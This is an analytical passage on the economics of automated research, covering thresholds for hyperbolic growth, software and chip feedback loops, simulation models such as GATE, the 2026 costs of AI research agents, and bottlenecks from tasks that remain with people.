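Spillovers between fields cause a similar error. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases, but gave up because too many kinds of research had contributed, from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Chips have the same problem to some degree, since better lasers and materials came partly from outside the industry. If half of the 35% yearly progress in chips came from outside research, the r for the industry's own research would be 2.5 instead of 5. Automating chip research alone would speed up only the half that came from the industry's own research.

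A wider definition of research effort can raise the estimate of r instead of lowering it. In a young field, the number of specialists grows very quickly from a small base, so counting a broader group can reduce the measured growth of research effort, which raises the estimate. For chess programs, one could count only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who studies game-playing software, and Erdil and colleagues see a case for both.

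Spillovers between American industries distort the economy-wide figure less, because the total includes them. But the United States also uses ideas from abroad, so a group of countries is a better test. In 18 rich countries, according to Ekerdt and Wu, the number of researchers doubled between 1980 and 2010, while productivity grew by about 1% a year until 2000 and more slowly soon afterwards. Productivity growth of 1% implies an r of about 0.43 and a loop gain of 0.7. If researchers' ability fell as fast as in the American estimate, r is about 0.9 and the loop gain is 1.5.

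## What if AI researchers improve the software and chips they run on?

A laboratory whose researchers are programs can sometimes add researchers without buying anything. If a new version of the software needs half as much computation per AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. New ideas can then add researchers within the laboratory without first raising output, and the threshold for hyperbolic growth is different.

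### A fixed stock of chips

Let C be the computing power of the laboratory's chips, and S the efficiency of its software, measured by how many AI researchers one unit of computing power can run. Research effort is then

R = C × S

If AI systems do all the software research, S takes the place of A in the idea production function:

dS/dt = δ × (C × S)^λ × S^φ

C is fixed, so it only changes the constant. Dividing by S gives

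g_S ∝ S^λ / S^(1−φ)

Growth accelerates if λ > 1−φ, or equivalently if r > 1, where λ and φ now describe software research alone. Because there is only one variable, the formula for hyperbolic growth applies with θ = λ − (1−φ). If r > 1, S therefore reaches a singularity in finite time, which researchers call a *software intelligence explosion*.

The loop through output has a lower threshold, 0.6 when labour's share is 60%, but that threshold applies to r for the whole economy, which Bloom and colleagues estimate at only about 0.3. In software the threshold is 1, and most estimates of r are close to that. Software can also improve without anyone building a factory first.

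A software explosion doesn't have to make anyone richer. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish "narrow" abilities, such as optimising AI training, from the "broad" abilities that most of the economy would pay for. Self-improvement needs only the narrow abilities, so they could accelerate while the broad ones lag behind.

### How fast would software accelerate?

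According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computation needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Software efficiency therefore improved about 2.5 times a year, a continuous growth rate of 94%. Suppose software improves at this rate just after AI systems take over the research.

With the default values in *GATE* (λ = 0.4 and 1−φ = 0.32), r is 1.25 and θ is 0.08, which puts the singularity about 13 years away. The growth rate takes nearly seven years to double, by which time software has improved about 5,800-fold. With the chess estimates (λ = 0.39 and 1−φ = 0.48), r is about 0.8 and growth slows, but the growth rate takes 12 years to halve, during which software improves about 2,200-fold.

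The two cases are on opposite sides of the threshold, but both involve years of very fast progress. An initial jump in research effort could matter more than which side a case is on. With λ at 0.4, a tenfold increase in effort from automation would make growth start 2.5 times as high and shorten the 13 years to about five.

Both calculations also assume that software can improve thousands of times over without reaching a limit. Many standard algorithms already run as fast as theory allows, at least on large problems. *GATE* therefore caps software efficiency, and the rate of improvement falls in proportion to the number of doublings left before the cap. Once software has made half of the possible doublings, it improves at half the rate it otherwise would.

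### Is an r above 1 enough?

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI systems can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption but keeps the chips and human staff fixed. In its model, some tasks always remain for people, although their share shrinks as AI improves, and extra work on one task can't easily make up for a shortage on another.

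An explosion then has two conditions. Efficiency must improve fast enough to supply more and more AI labour from the same chips, which is the condition r > 1 again. The share of tasks that only people can do must also shrink fast enough, because those tasks cap research however many AI researchers there are. At the degree of substitution that Tadepalli uses, halving this share raises the cap about sixfold. Research still reaches the cap if only efficiency improves, and if AI only gains new abilities, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

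To measure the second kind of progress, Tadepalli uses the length of the software and research tasks that AI systems complete half the time, which has doubled every four to seven months. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60–8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45–2.52). Both are above 1, though efficiency only slightly, and an explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all other inputs combined. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress explodes, while 85% in the fastest fifth do. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects poor data. The model also omits the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, counting only what runs the AI researchers.

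Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions the assumption that λ is constant, which implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps can't start until others finish. In Trammell's model, research effort is limited either by the number of researchers or by the technology for dividing up and recombining their work, whichever is scarcer. If that technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual condition holds. If it improves more slowly but still faster than the research frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it only keeps up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.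 An r above 1 is therefore no longer enough to guarantee a software explosion in this model, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

Cunningham and colleagues test whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate progress while people still do part of the work. They divide the path from software to new software into two steps. Better software makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems speed up research. The loop's strength is the product of the two steps' elasticities, and progress accelerates if it exceeds 1−φ. In the simple model above, the first elasticity is 1 and the second is λ, so the condition is λ > 1−φ.

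In their calibration, progress would accelerate by itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. They stress that the calculation is rough and see evidence that the figure has been rising recently.

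### Better chips

AI researchers could also design better chips, but a new design helps only once the new chips are installed, while better software can improve the performance of every existing chip at once. *GATE* includes this difference and assumes that computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete at about 30% a year. If a laboratory replaces its chips at that rate and a new design is twice as good, its total computing power is 26% higher after a year, and it takes 2.3 years to get half of the gain. Software that was twice as efficient would double the number of AI researchers immediately.

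The chip loop therefore requires a laboratory to keep buying chips, but its budget doesn't need to grow, because the same yearly spending buys more computing power as chips improve. If AI systems do all the chip research, growth accelerates when the returns to that research, r_H, exceed 1.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note, starts from an r_H of about 5 and adjusts it. Researchers supply perhaps 60% of the inputs to chip research, with equipment and materials supplying the rest, so doubling only the researchers gives an r_H of about 3. Better chips can also train more capable systems, which might double r_H to 6. The easiest improvements will run out, which might reduce it to 4. These adjustments are guesses, and chips may be approaching the limits of current technology, but r_H could fall a long way before it reached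 1.

When AI systems improve both software and chips, the two returns add up. If each r is 0.6, the combined r is 1.2, so growth accelerates even though neither loop would accelerate alone. Doubling the number of AI researchers eventually makes software about 1.5 times as efficient (2^0.6) and chips about 1.5 times as powerful. Together, these gains allow 2.3 times as many researchers, which is more than the initial doubling.

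Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would accelerate, and about a 65% chance that chip technology alone would. The chance rises to about 75% for the two together, and to about 90% when robots also build the chip factories. These estimates all leave out regulation and other human decisions that might slow progress.

### Adding the loop through output

The model of Davidson and colleagues combines these loops with the loop through output. Its four sectors are software research, research on chip quality, general research and the production of goods. The shares of people's current tasks that machines do in these sectors are written f_S, f_H, f_A and f_Y, respectively.

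Let X be the number of AI workers that the economy can run. More spending on chips, better chips and better software all raise X. If the economy spends a constant share of output on chips, then in the long run

g_X = g_Y + g_H + g_S

where g_H is the growth rate of chip quality. Now suppose that the number of AI workers rises by 1% and the number of people stays the same. The effects are as follows:

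- Software research effort rises by f_S%, so software eventually improves by f_S × r_S percent.
- Chip quality improves by f_H × r_H percent for the same reason.
- Labour in goods production rises by f_Y%. Once capital has caught up, output also rises by f_Y%, because doubling labour and capital doubles output.
- General ideas increase by f_A × r_A percent. Capital amplifies their effect on output, which rises by f_A × r_A/(1−α) percent.

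Each of these gains raises the number of AI workers again. If they add up to more than the original 1%, every trip round the loops is larger than the last, and growth is hyperbolic:

f_Y + f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A/(1−α) > 1

The left side is a combined loop gain. If machines do all the general research and nothing else, the gain reduces to r_A/(1−α), the loop gain for the whole economy when ideas multiply all inputs. If machines do all the work in goods production and nothing else, the gain equals 1, so any automated research puts the economy over the threshold.

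The published thresholds correspond to an r_S of 1, an r_H of 5, an r_A of 0.32 and a labour share of 60%. The values of r_S and r_H are much less certain than they look, because the earlier estimates for software and chips vary widely.

As an example, suppose machines do half of software research, 5% of chip research, and 10% of both general research and goods production. The sum is

0.10 + 0.50 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.10 × 0.53 = 0.90

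so growth isn't hyperbolic. If machines did 10% of chip research instead of 5%, the sum would be 1.15 and growth would be hyperbolic, although people would still do most of the work everywhere except in software.

### How much automation is enough?

| Where machines do a share f of the tasks | Combined loop gain | f at the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four sectors | 7.53 × f | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 × f | 17% |
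| Chip research only | 5 × f | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 × f | 100% |
| General research only | 0.53 × f | none is high enough |

Software research alone only reaches the threshold when machines do all of it, and even then growth is constant instead of accelerating. Chip research accounts for two thirds of the total in the first row, and automating one of its tasks counts for as much as automating five tasks in goods production. (In a column on the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, put that ratio at about ten. With the values above, ten is roughly the ratio between chip research and general research.)

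The 13% figure is surprisingly low, largely because the model combines tasks using a Cobb-Douglas production function. If machines do 13% of the tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI workers raises total labour effort about 2.5-fold (1,000^0.13), and further increases keep raising it. If the tasks left to people were a bottleneck, the same increase would achieve much less. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but find that growth can still be explosive if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

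The result also depends heavily on chips continuing to improve as they have. With Forethought's intermediate figure of 3 for r_H, the share of tasks that machines must do rises from 13% to 18% if every sector is automated, and from 20% to 33% if only chip research is. If chips were no easier to improve than software, with an r_H of 1, machines would have to do 28% of the tasks in every sector.

Growth would be much faster even before the economy reached the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks is enough to double long-run output growth. The combined loop gain is then 0.6, so the loops amplify each 1% that population growth adds to the workforce about 2.5 times. Output growth increases by slightly less than this because people do fewer of the tasks. The amplification is only 1.4 times at 4% automation but 10 times at 12%, so most of the effect comes from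 the last few percentage points before the threshold.

### A singularity in six years

In the simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, and the singularity comes within six years. The combined loop gain is

0.05 + 1 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 0.53 = 1.33

Software research alone provides 1 of the 1.33, and most of the remainder comes from chip research.

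Such a small amount of automation outside software can matter because software research is exactly at its threshold. If r_S is 1 and machines do all software research, the equation for the change in the growth rate becomes

dg_S/dt = λ × g_S × g_C

where g_C is the growth rate of computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, software improves at a constant rate. With any growth in computing power, it accelerates. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, as Davidson and colleagues note. If that continued and λ were 0.4, the growth rate of software would double about every 18 months. This alone would be only double-exponential growth. The 5% automation elsewhere makes it hyperbolic, because better software then also speeds up the growth of computing power.

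The six years therefore depend on how fast the economy adds chips, and Davidson and colleagues say physical constraints on building computing power will help decide whether and how fast such growth arrives. An economy that spends a constant share of output on chips can keep doubling them every seven months only if output or chip quality grows almost as fast. Davidson and colleagues describe the simulation as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it leaves out the bottlenecks they consider important.

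The combined loop gain also depends on the returns. With an r_S of 0.8 and an r_H of 3, the same automation gives a gain of 1.03. That is still above the threshold, but Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy so close to it may take many decades to reach its singularity. The gain rises with automation, from 1.13 at 15% in every sector to 1.51 at 20%, so from the same starting point the economy with 20% automation reaches its singularity sooner.

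### When investment responds

In these calculations the economy invests at given rates, whatever the return. Real firms would probably spend far more on chips if they expected machines to do most jobs soon, and less if they expected the chips to be obsolete within a year. In *GATE*, a simulation model from the research organisation Epoch AI, a planner decides each year how much output to consume and how much to invest in chips, other capital, and research on software and hardware, aiming for the highest possible consumption over time. The planner also divides computing power between training, which lets AI systems do more kinds of tasks, and running the systems already trained.

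In the model, a semiconductor factory takes around two years to build, and the cost of adding chips rises faster than the square of the speed at which the economy adds them. This gives the planner a reason to spread investment over time, so the economy can't jump to a higher growth path when AI improves. Like software efficiency, hardware efficiency has a ceiling, and the Earth's ability to shed heat limits total computing power.

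Even so, with the default settings, the simulated economy's growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70%, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). The default path also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. If investors doubt that full automation is possible and capture only part of the benefits of their research, and displaced workers can't change jobs, growth is slower but still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

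The optimal investment in AI for 2025 comes to $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The planner is willing to spend this much because the world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year, and AI would earn much of that after full automation. Accounting for doubts about automation and for benefits that investors can't capture lowers the figure only to about 15% of world output, far above actual investment. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main reason for the gap. The world may be investing too little, or investors may know about obstacles that the model leaves out.

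*GATE* also leaves out the loop that began this section. Its default r for software is 1.25, yet Potlogea and Ho write that a software intelligence explosion, as people usually imagine it, can't happen in the model. Research effort in the model is the money spent on research, so better software doesn't directly add researchers and can speed up later research only by first raising output. Software could improve a hundredfold in a year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000% a year. The model also omits productivity growth outside AI, so it has no counterpart to the term for general research in Davidson and colleagues' condition.

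These omissions make growth in *GATE* too slow, while the planner's perfect foresight probably makes it too fast. Epoch AI presents the results as consequences of the assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general pattern. In that pattern, unlike in the calculations with given investment rates, spending on chips rises long before machines can do most jobs, because the planner foresees the automation.

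## How much research can money buy in 2026?

By 2026, AI systems do enough research that we can observe the price of a machine researcher, p, in a few fields. That price varies enormously depending on what counts as research.

### The price of a day's work

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI *agents* on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, collected from specialists in subjects ranging from fluid flow to black holes. Agents are AI models that use tools such as web search and a programming environment without a person guiding each step. A leading expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and a physicist from a neighbouring field would need considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems for $116 in total, or $2.33 per problem. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions.

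A physicist who costs an employer $400 a day would be about 170 times as expensive. But physics research as a whole hasn't become 170 times cheaper, because solving these problems only requires applying known methods to new cases. Chandra and colleagues note that calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, chosen a question and put it in a form that can be calculated. In their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on uninteresting details and are poor at switching to a simpler question when the original is too hard. As of October 2026, agents working alone had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Calculation is one of several research tasks, so automating it raises ξ only by calculation's share of those tasks.

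The price is higher when an agent does more of the project. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting averaged 1.7 hours and $27 per task. Half the tasks cost less than about $15, but one in 20 cost more than $90. These are prices per attempt, so a correct result costs more when some attempts fail.

Experiments can cost far more than the AI researcher that runs them. *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a protein-design project in which its model Claude could spend up to $10,000 per target molecule on rented computing. Claude later spent just under four weeks improving more than 30 of the programs that scientists use for this work, and made them about four times as fast on average. If the whole bill fell in proportion, a $10,000 design would cost $2,500.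 The speedup is a small example of the software loop in the previous section, in which research by AI makes further research cheaper.

The price of AI is also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by a factor of 13 each year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

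Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and two years later they fall 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Part of the fall would then come from lower profit margins, which can't shrink forever. The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold for a harder set.

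After a 13-fold fall in price, the same budget buys 13 times as many AI researchers of a given ability. If λ is 0.4, the default for AI software in *GATE*, they would find new ideas 2.8 times as fast, provided they could do every research task. But a laboratory that needs the newest abilities has to pay for them before their price falls.

### Large teams of agents

Money can also buy many agents at once, and λ determines how much faster they make progress. The table compares four projects in mathematics. A *token* is the fragment of a word that a model reads or writes as one unit. The software developer Simon Willison calculates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. The last column applies this price to every project.

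| Project | Agents | Time | Output tokens | Cost at $50 per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first run | dozens | 11 days | 6 billion | $300,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | 2 billion | $100,000 |
| Navier–Stokes equations | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion | $6.5 million |
| Bound for the Riemann zeta function | not given | two sessions | 31 million | $1,550 |

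These costs are rough because all four projects used internal or early models, whose running costs may differ. They also leave out the tokens the agents read. In *TheoPhysEval*, output tokens at this price account for about 40% of GPT-6 Astra's bill, so the true costs could easily be twice as high. OpenAI's executives spoke of "millions of dollars" for Navier–Stokes, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

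The two Fermat runs look like a natural test of λ. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had rewritten Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin 2026) describes the second run, which was 9.2 times as fast as the first, taking 28.7 hours instead of 264. If "dozens" of agents means 50, their number rose 20-fold, which implies a λ of about 0.74.

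Measuring effort in tokens gives a very different estimate of λ. The second team wrote a third as many tokens as the first in a ninth of the time, so it produced them about three times as fast. If tripling effort made research nine times as fast, λ would be about 2, but avoiding duplicated work can raise λ to 1 at most. The second team also had a newer model, 47 lemmas proved in the first run and a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, but worked without the first run's specialised software or a researcher's guidance. Because the runs differed in so many ways, neither 0.74 nor 2 is a usable estimate.

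The runs are better evidence that λ depends on how the agents organise their work. In the first project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of one another's work and stopped coordinating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that splits a theorem into smaller statements and tracks which ones are ready to prove. In trials before the second run, teams of 100 agents shared one machine, and Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the trials because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. A team of 1,000 became possible once each agent had its own machine and all of them shared a database where they could claim tasks and leave notes. In Trammell's model, the technology for dividing up and recombining work can limit research, and these tools are examples of that technology.

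The second team also had a clear hierarchy, with one lead and 999 helpers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one uses another like a tool, with a defined request and result. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and nobody in charge. Checking a known proof suits a hierarchy because the lead can see in advance roughly how to divide the work, and Lean can immediately check whether each piece is correct. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what such checking can now do.

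OpenAI's agents produced new mathematics when they proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents were autonomous but worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person.

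Such a result is compatible with almost any λ. A team of 1,000 agents would have needed ten times as long (about 37 days) if λ were 1, and 2.5 times as long (about nine days) if λ were 0.4. Both are very short for a problem on which the Clay Mathematics Institute put a $1 million prize in 2000, so we can't tell from the success alone which value of λ is right.

OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, and more than half of their tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. A success picked from that list probably overstates what the same number of agents would achieve on an average problem. To measure λ, a laboratory would have to run 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, all using the same model, on the same set of problems and count the failures too.

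New results don't always need a large team. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, in two sessions and with about 1/4,000 of the output tokens that Navier–Stokes took. If a better model can replace thousands of weaker ones, a measure of λ that counts only agents understates what a research budget can buy.

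### From code to finished software

Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check. Software is closer to ordinary research and development, and companies have records of what their programmers produced before and after they started using AI.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output per developer rose from 21 *pull requests* (proposed changes to the company's code) a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Many other things changed over that period, so the study also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. The main estimate from this comparison is a 46% increase. Two stricter methods give only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though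 they probably understate an effect that grows with experience.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests rose 1.7-fold over the same months, so spending per pull request went from less than $2 to about $19. Spending rose even though the price of a fixed level of AI ability was falling fast, because the developers used far more AI.

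Pull requests rose by roughly 0.18% for each 1% increase in spending. This resembles ξ more than λ, because people still did part of the work. It is a poor estimate of either, since spending started from almost nothing and AI models improved during the period. The purchase still looks cheap in absolute terms. If a developer costs $15,000 a month, the company added less than 6% to that cost and, on the main estimate, got 46% more pull requests.

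Some of the added work fell on the people who check code. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose only by half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, which is some evidence that quality held up, although many defects never lead to a reversal. In repositories created before 2022, AI raised output by only 12%, which wasn't statistically significant, so a company with many old systems might gain much less.

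The gains shrink further before software reaches customers. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised developers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. If coding is one of several tasks in a Cobb-Douglas production function, 2.8 times as much coding and 1.3 times as many releases imply an exponent on coding of about a quarter. The other tasks would include deciding what to build, testing it and getting it to users.

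The two studies are consistent, because a pull request comes between writing code and releasing a product. Releases are the better measure for the idea production function, since code that nobody uses doesn't raise output. They are still imperfect, because a release can contain a major advance or just a change of colour.

The same problem affects reports from AI laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues use reports of faster engineers to estimate how strongly AI speeds up AI research, but an engineer who writes code twice as fast may not double the laboratory's progress. Tests on whole pieces of work are more informative. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on its capabilities index, on its own staff's tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI is a research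 organisation, so its tasks are probably closer to research than coding tests are, but a model could fall short of that standard and still do a large share of an employee's work.

### Chips and the wider economy

The equation for research effort, R = m × Y/p, treats the price p as independent of how much the economy buys. In 2026, demand for AI chips exceeds supply, and memory chips are scarce too. A laboratory that spends more may therefore push up the price or take chips that another laboratory would have used.

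Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI, while Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If all buyers had increased their spending fourfold, each unit of computing would have cost about 54% more, and each 1% of extra spending would have bought only about 0.7% more computing. A permanent shortage of that kind would multiply ξ by 0.7. If research were fully automated and r matched Bloom and colleagues' estimate, the loop gain would fall from 0.53 to 0.37.

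The effect resembles Goolsbee's finding that government research spending raises scientists' wages, but companies can build more chip factories. Shipments of the TPUs that Broadcom supplies, a type of AI chip, rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. Their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were also more powerful. The supply of at least some chips can therefore respond quickly, and a shortage may delay the purchase of research effort without permanently reducing ξ.

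The number of agents that the world can run is also growing faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI's separate measure of the capacity to run agents, which accounts for memory and the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year. The world could therefore run many more agents with only a moderate increase in computing power, but this makes the supply of memory more important.

So far, laboratories have bought more research mainly by raising m, the share of output they spend. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, which covers both research and serving customers, rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while world output grew by only a few percent a year. If the spending kept quadrupling every year, it would pass $25 trillion, the amount that *GATE*'s planner would invest in AI worldwide, in less than five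 years.

The share m can't keep rising at that pace. Once it stops rising, the budget for machine research can grow only as fast as output, so the loop depends on AI research making the economy more productive. The economist Jason Furman calls the signs of such gains debatable in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026).

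## What if some inputs to research cannot be bought?

A laboratory with an unlimited budget for machines could still run short of human judgement, volunteers for a clinical trial or records of how people use a product. But the condition Γ > 1 relies on a constant exponent ξ for purchasable capital in research, which means that 1% more machines always increases the flow of new ideas by the same percentage, however scarce the other inputs become.

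This holds only if the *elasticity of substitution* between machines and the other inputs, ε, is exactly 1. It measures how readily a laboratory can replace one input with another. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use ε% more machines per researcher. At ε = 1, the share of its spending that goes on machines is constant, and so is ξ. If ε is below 1, the inputs are gross complements, and the share shrinks as machines become plentiful, which reduces ξ.

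### A project in two halves

Suppose that ε is 0.5. Let X be AI labour, H the number of human researchers and f the share of research tasks that AI systems do. Research effort is then

R = 1 / [f²/X + (1−f)²/H]

With f fixed at one half, research behaves like a one-year project in which AI systems do the first six months of work and people do the last six. Ten times as much AI labour cuts the AI systems' work to 18 days. The project then takes about 6.6 months, so the laboratory finishes 1.8 times as many projects a year. Even if the AI systems' work took no time, the laboratory could only double its output. The table gives research effort as a multiple of its starting level, where AI labour equals human labour.

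| AI labour | Research effort, ε = 1 | Research effort, ε = 0.5 | Gain from 1% more AI labour, ε = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 2.00 | 0.001% |

If λ is 1, the last column is ξ. In the earlier example, where σ was 1 and α, ξ and φ were all one half, Γ was 2. With the same number of people, tripling AI labour would lower Γ to 1, and a tenfold increase would lower ξ to 0.09 and Γ to 0.36.

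If φ is below 1, no value of λ can produce a singularity, because research effort never more than doubles. When AI systems do half of the tasks, the same people can put twice the effort into each remaining task, so the economy at best resembles one with four times as many human researchers and no AI. Growth in such an economy slows as ideas get harder to find. A φ above 1 would produce a singularity, but human researchers could then produce one without AI.

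### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the American economy as a set of tasks that must all be done. They call the scarce tasks weak links and set ε at 0.3. A meta-analysis of substitution between capital and labour gives an average of 0.3, and two recent studies give values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits on ε, because they also capture firms moving whole tasks from workers to machines.

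Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If the elasticity were above 1, cheaper computing should have raised that share.

Nobody has kept a record of which tasks machines took over and when. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and judge how far machines did each one in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

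The same model limits what AI can achieve by doing a fixed set of tasks extremely well. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of income and machines become infinitely productive at it, total output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would add less than 1% to output at ε = 0.3. If cognitive work worth a third of income became infinitely productive, output would rise by just under 20% at ε = 0.3 and by 50% at ε = 0.5.

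Jones and Tonetti then assume that ideas improve the machines and that better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential task always needs a person.

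In these simulations, when the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth is explosive if a quantity that Jones and Tonetti call Φ exceeds 1. Like Γ, Φ is the returns to research multiplied by the effect of ideas on output, including the effect of the added machines. It is 0.95 in the private-business version and 2.06 in the computer version. Weak links also delay the singularity. In the computer version, a one-variable formula puts it 23 years away, but it takes about 40 years in the full simulation.

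The quality of the automation data matters because Φ is so close to 1. The paper approximates Φ as (0.5% + 1.43x)/3%, where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. For private business, x starts at 1.7%. If ChatGPT's answers made automation look twice as fast as it was, the true Φ would be about 0.6 instead of nearly 1.

### Weak links in the laboratory

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make as much progress as possible. Jones usually sets ε at 0.5, based on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields that found complementarity in every field and a median elasticity of about 0.5. But that study compared teams with different people, not laboratories with different machines.

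Machines, materials and buildings account for about a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at everything they do now, research would become 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those tasks, because the rest needed equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges, research would become 1.44 times as fast. Benjamin Jones points out that a computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime, but economics hasn't sped up by nearly as much.

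AI achieves far more by taking over tasks that people do now. The table shows results from the model's formula, assuming machines are infinitely productive at every task they perform.

| Share of current human tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed of research |
| --- | --- |
| none | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 80% | 56 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold acceleration therefore requires machines to take over slightly more than half of the tasks, however intelligent they are. Beyond that point they don't have to be superhuman. If they take over 80%, a tenfold improvement in their productivity is about enough.

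A tenfold acceleration in some fields wouldn't make the whole economy grow ten times as fast, because slower fields would hold it back. Slow tasks also hold back progress within each field, and Benjamin Jones calls the combination a double bottleneck. The 2026 finding that AI raised coding activity much more than software releases looks like a bottleneck within one field, although a small exponent on coding would also explain it.

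### How fast automation has to move

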